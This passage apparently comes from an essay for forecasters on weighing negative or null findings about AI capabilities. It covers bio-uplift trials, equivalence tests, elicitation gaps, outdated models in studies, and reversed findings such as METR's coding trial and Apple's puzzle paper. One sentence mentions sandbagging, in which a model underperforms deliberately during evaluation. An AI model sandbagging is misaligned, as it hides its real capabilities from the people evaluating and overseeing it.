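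Participants' progress through the tasks points the same way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because everyone who completes a late step has completed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted all four tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate coin tosses, in which case the odds against a score that lopsided in AI's favor would be about 180,000 to 1. The result also depends on the choice of steps. The team had registered a halfway mark for one task in advance, and the AI group was very slightly behind on it.

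A second model avoids most of this problem by using only the furthest step that each participant reached. Under this model, the probability that AI users got further was between 81% and 96% for the four tasks. Mid-2025 AI probably helped novices get started and get further. That matters to a forecaster who thinks a determined person would have more than eight weeks, because participants who had reached a late step by the end of the trial might have finished with more time, though the trial did not test this.

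### Testing whether an effect is small enough to dismiss

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. To conclude that AI does not help enough to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to care about. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the true effect is smaller than this in each direction. If both tests are significant, the researcher can dismiss the effect as too small to matter, without claiming that it is exactly zero.

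Halsey illustrates this with invented data on the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting. The smallest difference that would matter is 10 beats a minute. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, with a P-value of 0.245, but that result alone doesn't show whether the true difference is too small to matter. In one version, both one-sided tests are significant, so the biologist can conclude that any difference is smaller than 10 beats a minute. In another, one of the two tests has a P-value of 0.437, so the biologist can conclude only that more data are needed.

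A reader can usually run an equivalence test without software by looking at the 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies within the range of effects too small to matter, the test is significant at the 5% level. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, and each allows a 5% error at one end of the interval.

Hong and colleagues published a 95% interval for the main outcome, which implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.2. Only the upper end matters to someone worried about misuse, and it rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. In absolute terms, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6.9 points in favor of AI. Righetti's essay for METR gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial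 rules out an uplift of that size for the AI available at the time.

The conclusion depends on how large an effect counts as meaningful, so the researcher should choose that threshold before seeing the data. Otherwise somebody could pick a tripling to call AI harmless, or a doubling to call the trial uninformative. A forecaster who reads that a study "found no meaningful uplift" should look for the effect size its authors considered meaningful. If they never named one, the forecaster should use the upper end of the confidence interval.

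### Nulls from very small trials

A high P-value does not make a null result stronger. A trial with five people in each group and one success in each would have a P-value of 0.78, practically the same as the biology trial's 0.76. But its likelihood ratio for an odds ratio of 3 would be 0.77, compared with 0.16 for the biology trial.

Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. On average, the results were strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, which is more encouraging than Altman and Bland's experience with small trials. But the strength of the evidence varied widely, and the P-value did not reliably predict it. Sample size was a better but still imperfect guide.

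*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had only the internet to help them, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The task was a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five AI users and one of the five internet-only users completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

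None of these differences is significant, and hardly any result could have been. With five people per group, a one-sided test reaches significance only if successes in the AI group outnumber those in the internet group by 4 to 0, 5 to 0 or 5 to 1. If 60% of internet users can finish within two attempts, as in the pilot, and AI guarantees success, the study had only a 9% chance of a significant result. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore about 0.92, which lowers a forecaster's probability that AI has the largest possible effect from 50% to 48%.

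The counts are weak evidence in the other direction. For an odds ratio of 3, the score of 3 to 1 on the first attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 2.0 in favor of AI, and the score of 4 to 3 after two attempts gives 1.2. A laboratory test then did not detect the protein in the samples of one person in each group who had finished, which reduces the score to 3 to 2 and the ratio to 1.1. A forecaster could defend using any of these ratios, but none should change a risk estimate much.

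The pilot's design also made uplift harder to detect. Staff offered help to participants who were stuck, which would tend to raise the internet group's success rate and leave less room for AI to improve on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that their task was too easy to show uplift well, and recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. The biology trial used such a task, but few people completed it with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because participants and settings vary too much for formal significance tests. Such descriptions may well show where AI fails people, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how far to move a probability.

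A second null result from a small trial does not confirm the first, either. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticizes large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Researchers can nearly always meet that standard by making their samples small enough. If another ten-person study of AI and biology found no significant difference, the combined evidence against uplift would be barely stronger than the evidence from the biology trial alone.

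### Zero successes in a row

Evaluators often test an AI system without a comparison group, and the system may fail every attempt. The usual formula for a confidence interval does not work in this case, because it gives an interval of zero width around a success rate of zero, as if a few failures had proved success impossible. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent failures.

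The rule comes from finding the highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing only failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 5%, but not one of 3%. They advise using the rule only for more than 30 cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also call it very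 accurate when the number of cases, *n*, is large, and note that the exact bound is not hard to compute. Evaluators of AI systems often make far fewer than 30 attempts at an expensive task, so they need the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures in a row | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Likelihood ratio for a system that succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% | 0.73 |
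| 10 | 30% | 26% | 0.35 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | below 0.001 |

Three failures are consistent with a success rate of more than 60%, so they barely count as a negative finding. The last column compares a system that succeeds one time in ten with one that never succeeds. Ten failures cut the odds that the system has the 10% success rate by a factor of about three, while 30 failures cut them by a factor of more than 20.

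The upper bound on the success rate differs from a best guess. After 30 failures the bound is nearly 10%, but someone who at first considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would give the next attempt about a 3% chance of success. With no successes in the data, the best guess depends heavily on the prior, and a forecaster with good reason to think the task impossible for current systems could reasonably guess far lower.

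Even a low upper bound may not be reassuring if an attacker can try many times. After 300 failures the bound is 1%, and a system that succeeded 1% of the time would be expected to succeed ten times in a thousand attempts. That is close to having the capability if failed attempts take little time and money and nobody notices them, but it is much less useful to the attacker if each one takes weeks in a laboratory or alerts the police. The bound also applies only to the setup the evaluators used.

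## Whether the test showed what the system can do

A power calculation assumes that the AI performs as well in the study as it would in the situation the forecaster cares about. If the testers prompt a model badly, leave out tools it needs or choose a cheaper version, a trial with a calculated power of 90% may have almost no chance of detecting the capability. Adding participants doesn't help much, because they all use the same poorly set-up system.

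Two studies of mid-2025 AI show how much the result can depend on the setting. The biology trial found no significant benefit from AI in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices many of the same models for solving biology problems on a computer. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it.

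### How test conditions hide a capability

Small handicaps in a test can add up to a large one. If nine independent handicaps each cut performance by 10%, about 39% of it is left. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) consider a benchmark of real software bugs on which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems at its best settings. They estimate that nine downgrades, such as turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and taking away its tools, would reduce the score to 9.9%. This figure is a rough illustration, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also involve a change of model.

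Weak prompting can hide a model's knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An expert who knows which hint to give could therefore get more from these agents than their scores suggest. A novice probably couldn't, because knowing what to look for is much of the skill that the benchmark tests.

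Sometimes the task doesn't match the claim. AI helped on seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight benchmarks. On the other, a long virology problem, the group with AI averaged 53% and the group without it 58%. The testers had given every participant the published paper that the problem was built on, so nobody had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and when they tested models alone on this benchmark, they scored refusals as zero. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, not that the model was unable to answer.

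A model may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

### What the users contributed

A trial of people using AI measures the model and its users together. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, ten participants had no science background. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had studied science and could program, and most did a single coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

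Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The effect is large by either measure, although the results on written questions come from only ten people.

The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI averaged 25%. On another benchmark, the best model scored 61% and the assisted novices 42%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. Testing only assisted novices can therefore understate what a model can do by itself, while a test of the model alone can underestimate what a person can do with its help.

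One likely reason is that the novices trusted the models too little. Most of them (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, although they were often poorly equipped to judge them. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring might serve people less well in a laboratory, where the same generation of models gave a good deal of wrong advice.

In the biology trial, all participants had four hours of general training in how to use chatbots. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their use over the trial ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment that was going wrong. A practiced user would probably have got more help from the models.

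However, Hong and colleagues did not find that heavier users did better. Neither the number of tokens per session nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at growing cells, the only task they analyzed this way because too few people completed the others. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the analysis could have missed a considerable benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Neither measure of use accounts for the quality of the prompts.

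Practice during the trial did not obviously solve the problem either. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while people without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that the models contributed to the participants' failures. One of the core tasks began with a choice of materials from a supplied list, which participants could work out on a computer before starting any hands-on work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 completed the task. That implied a 21% success rate at the hands-on stage and made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.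 The later analysis found that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 had reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at that stage was therefore as high as 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice on this choice, and they handled poorly written prompts badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. If bad advice caused much of the failure, the trial is weaker evidence about future AI than if poor manual skill had caused it, because developers can correct a model's errors much faster than novices can acquire manual skill.

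### Why a trial may understate or overstate real effects

Luca Righetti warns in an essay for METR that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate what AI does outside them. Righetti says they might understate it because participants may be slow to learn how to use the models well, and because other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so they had little time to learn what either could do.

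Other conditions made the trial easier than real life. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. The organizers had divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that somebody could complete a whole project alone. The effect of these conditions on the difference between the groups is less clear, because AI might also have helped with the parts the trial left out.

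Testing without safety filters would tend to overstate the help available to the public, though this may not have mattered much in mid-2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

For a forecaster, a finding that AI did not help is stronger evidence about real life than about the trial if the trial's conditions were more favorable than real life, and weaker if they were less favorable. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate and think it may understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

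### Old and cheaper models in published research

Much published research on AI capabilities has tested models that were not the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of academic publications and found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. Where a paper tested several models, they compared only the strongest with the best available. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available at the time of testing.

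The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI calculates it with a method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams have to be compared on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and assumes that a model's expected score on each depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers from benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is otherwise arbitrary. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialized model may rank low despite being very capable in its own field.

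How much ten points matter depends on the task. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%, so a study of the weaker model could report a failure where the stronger one would mostly succeed. On WeirdML, where scores rise less steeply, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. On a hypothetical benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 170, they would score 0.2% and 1.5%, and a study of either would report failure. The online essay *a benchmark is a sensor* argues more generally that questions of similar difficulty only distinguish between models whose capabilities are near that difficulty.

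The size of the median gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor calculated a gap for 12,668 papers and, where they found no date, assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a year and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, but their smaller gap is a good reason not to apply the ten-point figure to a study whose model and test date a forecaster can look up.

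Sometimes it is unclear even which model a paper tested. Gringras and Salahshoor recorded the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or an older model for 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026. Only 33 of these papers named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so some of them may have tested a much better model.

Abstracts seldom help readers notice such problems. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21% of the full texts they could check disclosed whether it was on. A reader who sees in an abstract that "AI cannot" do something usually has to check the methods section to find out which model was tested, and may not find its settings there either.

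Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that negative conclusions come disproportionately from outdated models. They compared how far behind the best model the models tested in negative and positive papers were. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best one, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out the models in negative papers being much further behind, at least if the papers were labeled correctly. The software that labeled conclusions as positive or negative fell slightly short of the accuracy the team had required in advance.

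Using older models may still affect a study's conclusions, because this result compares the ages and grades of models across different papers on different tasks, and nobody reran the negative studies with better models. The gap between the tested model and the best current one is the same for positive and negative findings, but it matters more for negative ones. If an older model can do a task, the best current model probably can too, but if an older model fails, the best one may still succeed.

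A large gap between what a study tested and the frontier doesn't prove the study wrong either, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. Their audit can't show whether a particular conclusion would change with a better model or better settings. Somebody has to repeat the test to find that out.

### Rigorous studies and reruns

The most careful studies often test older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. For the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review), the gap was three months. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version.

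Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to the choice of model, which researchers could change, so slow research may not be the main cause. In 62% of the randomized trials, the developer had stopped releasing new versions of the model family under test. Among studies of families still in development, randomized trials were no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials. The biology trial shows that a large trial can be more current, since it used the leading models of its day and its results came out six months after it ended. A forecaster who ranks studies only by statistical power will tend to favor those with the most outdated models.

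Researchers seldom check whether a finding holds for a newer model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40, a newer version of at least one tested model was already available. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor, and one more had added a newer model late as a check. Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures don't show how common the problem is across the field.

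Iacono expects claims about what AI can or cannot do to be among the first to go out of date, while findings about people and institutions may last longer. The biology trial's finding that the models gave bad advice was out of date within about a year, but novices may continue to struggle to recognize bad advice.

Iacono suggests rerunning a small set of the most informative cases on a new model instead of repeating the whole study. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of mid-2025 and 2026 models is this kind of check. It shows that one known cause of failure is gone, though it can't show that newer models would raise novices' success rate in the laboratory.

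### Discounting sensitivity for test conditions

A forecaster can allow for these problems by estimating the chance that elicitation was adequate for the claim in question. Suppose a trial has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If elicitation was certainly adequate, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If there is only a 60% chance that it was adequate, and poor elicitation would have hidden the effect entirely, power falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the ratio rises to 0.52/0.95, or about 0.55. A forecaster who started at 50% should then end at 35% instead of 17%.

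This slightly overstates the discount, because a trial that hides the effect still produces a false positive 5% of the time. Counting those raises sensitivity to 50% and lowers the ratio to 0.53. The exact calculation is also the easier one to use. If poor elicitation makes a capable system look just like an incapable one, the result of a badly elicited test has a likelihood ratio of 1. The discounted ratio is then an average, where *q* is the chance of adequate elicitation:

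discounted ratio = *q* × original ratio + (1 − *q*)

| Chance of adequate elicitation | Original ratio of 0.5 | Original ratio of 0.21 | Original ratio of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

This discount weakens the strongest results most, such as the ratio of 0.03 from the biology trial's counts for a fivefold increase in the odds of success. The discounted ratio cannot fall below 1 − *q* however large the sample, as with repeated failures by a single approach.

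Poor elicitation often weakens an effect without hiding it. Suppose skilled use of mid-2025 AI would have tripled novices' odds of success, but there is a 40% chance that the participants' actual use could only have doubled them. The trial's counts gave a likelihood ratio, relative to no effect, of 0.16 for a tripling and 0.42 for a doubling. The discounted ratio for the claim about skilled use is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.42, or 0.26. A forecaster who started at 50% would end at 21%, compared with 14% without the discount. If poor use would have removed the benefit altogether, the ratio would be 0.50 and the forecaster would end at 33%.

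The discount depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A forecaster asking whether AI helps novices with four hours of training needs little or no discount, because the trial tested that, while one asking about a determined person with a year to practice needs a larger discount. If the question is about the best AI available at the time and the study used a weaker model, *q* must also include the chance that the tested model was close enough to the best.

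A figure such as 60% is easier to defend when the forecaster builds it from parts. There might be an 80% chance that the prompts and tools were good enough and a 75% chance that the model was, which multiply to 60% if the two are independent. They often aren't, because a team that can't afford the best model may also spend less on tools. If the same studies tend to get both right, the chance of both is higher than 60%, though it can't exceed 75%.

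Funders can use the same arithmetic to decide what to pay for next. If the chance of adequate elicitation is 60%, raising a trial's power from 80% to 95% lowers the ratio of a null result from 0.53 to 0.43. Keeping the power at 80% and instead raising the chance of adequate elicitation to 90% lowers it to 0.29.

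## How often negative findings are overturned, and how soon

A forecaster who discounts a null result for weak elicitation is guessing how often such results turn out to be wrong. A measured base rate would be better, but no published study appears to have tracked a set of negative findings about AI and counted how many were overturned. The forecaster therefore has to rely on a study of saturated benchmarks, some well-documented cases and the record of null results in other sciences.

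### What counts as overturned

People call a finding overturned in three different situations:

- The tested system could do the task after all, and the test failed to bring this out. The finding was mistaken.
- The finding was right about the tested system, but a newer system can do the task. The finding has been overtaken.
- Somebody claimed that no system of a certain type could do the task, and then one did. The claim of impossibility was false.

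GPT-3's below-chance score on a language benchmark understated the model's ability, since the same model scored above 70% with better prompts. The early ARC-AGI-3 scores are out of date because newer models have far surpassed the ones tested.

A forecaster needs separate rates for mistaken and overtaken findings because the two rates are used in different parts of the calculation. The rate of mistakes helps to estimate the chance that elicitation was inadequate, which weakens the likelihood ratio. The rate of overtaking helps to estimate the chance that a newer system will acquire the capability by the forecast date. A forecaster who uses the combined rate in both places counts the same reversals twice.

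Claims that AI cannot do something are the easiest negative findings to overturn, because a single success by any system, using any tools, refutes them. The experiment behind such a claim may have been sound and only the generalization wrong, so a list of failed impossibility claims is weak evidence of how often studies are wrong.

The count also depends on how well the newer system has to do the task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. By November 2026 the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each variant four times. The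 same five models got all 16 answers right for 80.5% to 92.4% of the sets. Newer models have therefore overcome nearly all of the failures if one correct answer is enough, but a fair number remain if the task demands consistency.

### Benchmark saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a count in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and called a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separated the best models. Twenty-nine were highly or very highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant, but when the team analyzed many properties together, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation, with larger tests less saturated. Keeping the test questions private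 made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

Many benchmarks began as demonstrations of what AI could not do, so it is tempting to read "nearly half are saturated" as "nearly half of negative findings have fallen". But Akhtar and colleagues' index measures how closely the top models are bunched together:

saturation index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

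An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. If the five best models score between 8% and 10% on a test of 400 questions, *R* is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, using the paper's formula for the standard error. The benchmark then counts as very highly saturated, even though every model fails at least nine questions in ten. If the best model instead scores 95% and the fifth-best 60%, *R* is 2.9 and the index is close to zero, although the best model can do nearly everything that earlier ones could not.

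Akhtar and colleagues recognize the first problem. They call bunching at a low score "stagnation" and warn readers not to mistake it for a solved task. However, their index doesn't distinguish between the two, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the highest possible score. Even when scores are bunched near 100%, the index doesn't show whether early reports of failure were mistaken or later overtaken, or whether the answers had leaked into training data.

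The age figures are also a poor basis for estimating a saturation rate. If benchmarks saturated at a constant monthly rate, and those in the youngest group were about a year old on average, 43% saturation at one year would imply about 94% at five years, but only 54.5% of the oldest group was saturated. Some benchmarks may resist saturation. Researchers also stop using saturated benchmarks, and the study mostly selected ones still in use, so its sample is missing some of the old benchmarks that saturated.

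### The METR developer trial and its sequel

METR's trial of AI coding tools is the best-documented case of a negative finding with a follow-up. Its 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each supplied real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the same people worked with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

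When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 19% slowdown had a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. It also included the caveat that future models might well speed up programmers in the same setting.

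The interval from 2% to 39% accounts for chance within this group of people and projects, but not for how much the group may differ from others. Suppose the effect of AI varies between settings about as much as treatment effects vary between medical trials, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. The true effect of the same early-2025 tools on a different group could then plausibly range from 50% less time per task to 142% more. A later study could therefore find that AI saves time even if the tools had not improved.

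METR (2026) ran the second experiment with 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the original trial.

| Group | Tools | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original programmers | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning programmers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

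Both later estimates differ significantly from the original one, but neither differs significantly from no effect. If the estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, the difference from the original estimate has a P-value of about 0.02 for the returning programmers and 0.03 for the new ones. The data are therefore stronger evidence that something changed between the experiments than that AI had begun to save time.

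Part of that change may have come from how the experiment was run. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of the programmers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the estimated speedup is too small because some programmers held back tasks and others refused to take part. At least one participant in the original trial also later described holding back tasks that seemed too daunting to do without AI.

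The averages may also hide large differences between programmers. One reanalysis of the second experiment found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. But the programmers averaged only about 14 tasks each, so one of them was bound to look much faster than the rest by luck.

Newer evidence points towards a speedup, but none of it repeats the original comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by less, with median estimates from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the trial's participants had been about their speed, gave the lowest estimates of value. In a small randomized experiment on a different kind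 of work, checking whether published scientific code reproduces its results, people were about twice as fast with AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people's reluctance to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison measures progress between models, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using either model is better than working alone.

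Even if AI tools speed up coding, companies may not produce finished software correspondingly faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times and found that the tools raised coding productivity, but output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. METR's trial counted the time programmers spent on their tasks both before and after review.

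The slowdown METR found in 2025 probably no longer holds with newer tools. Nothing in the later evidence suggests that the finding was wrong about the tools and people METR tested.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the most widely discussed negative finding of that year. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so the researchers could raise the difficulty in steps. They took 25 samples from each model at each size. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to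 write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving the models an explicit procedure to follow did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Some readers went further, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, who asked in the title of a newsletter post whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for language models.

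The replies attacked different parts of the finding. Part of the result was mistaken for one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested only solvable versions and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs.

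The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. The *Comment* asked several models, including one that Apple had tested, to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle rather than list every move. They nearly always succeeded. But the *Comment* describes this test as preliminary, and the models could have memorized the standard program for such a well-known puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had models work through the moves in smaller stages, and they still began to fail at around eight disks.

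*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. A constant, very low error rate is enough to cause a collapse that looks like the sudden loss of an ability. The paper reproduced the collapse even though the prompt told the model how to find every move, and accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, 36% of the time. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed.

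Engineers can reduce the effect of such errors without a better model. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that divides the puzzle into single moves and has several copies of a model vote on each one. It completed the 20-disk version, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

Apple's finding that the models it tested could not write out long solutions in one go still holds. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar collapse on nine puzzles ten months later, although the models it tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated from 2025. The broader claim one might take from Apple's finding, that systems built on language models cannot carry out long procedures, was overturned five months after Apple published it.

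### Ten findings and what became of them

A similar reversal had happened earlier in tests of planning. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve about a third of a set of simple block-stacking problems, and almost none when they disguised the names of the objects and actions. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved nearly all of the original problems and about half of the disguised ones.

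Progress was faster in mathematics. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., March 2025) reported that every model tested scored below 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs. Four months later, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (Frieder and Hart, 2025) responded to the excitement over those scores with an algebra problem that all 16 models tested had failed to solve, although its solution had been online for years.

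The table counts months from the publication of the finding to the publication of the later result.

| Finding | Later result | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solves 35% of block-stacking problems and under 1% of disguised ones (May 2023) | o1-preview solves 98% and 53% (September 2024) | 16 | Overtaken |
| GPT-4o scores 5% on ARC-AGI (June 2024) | OpenAI's o3 scores 76% (December 2024) | 6 | Overtaken |
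| Models score under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (March 2025) | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 4 | Overtaken, on a similar exam |
| Models fail to get six or more pairs across a river (June 2025) | The puzzle has no solution at that size (June 2025) | Under 1 | Mistaken |
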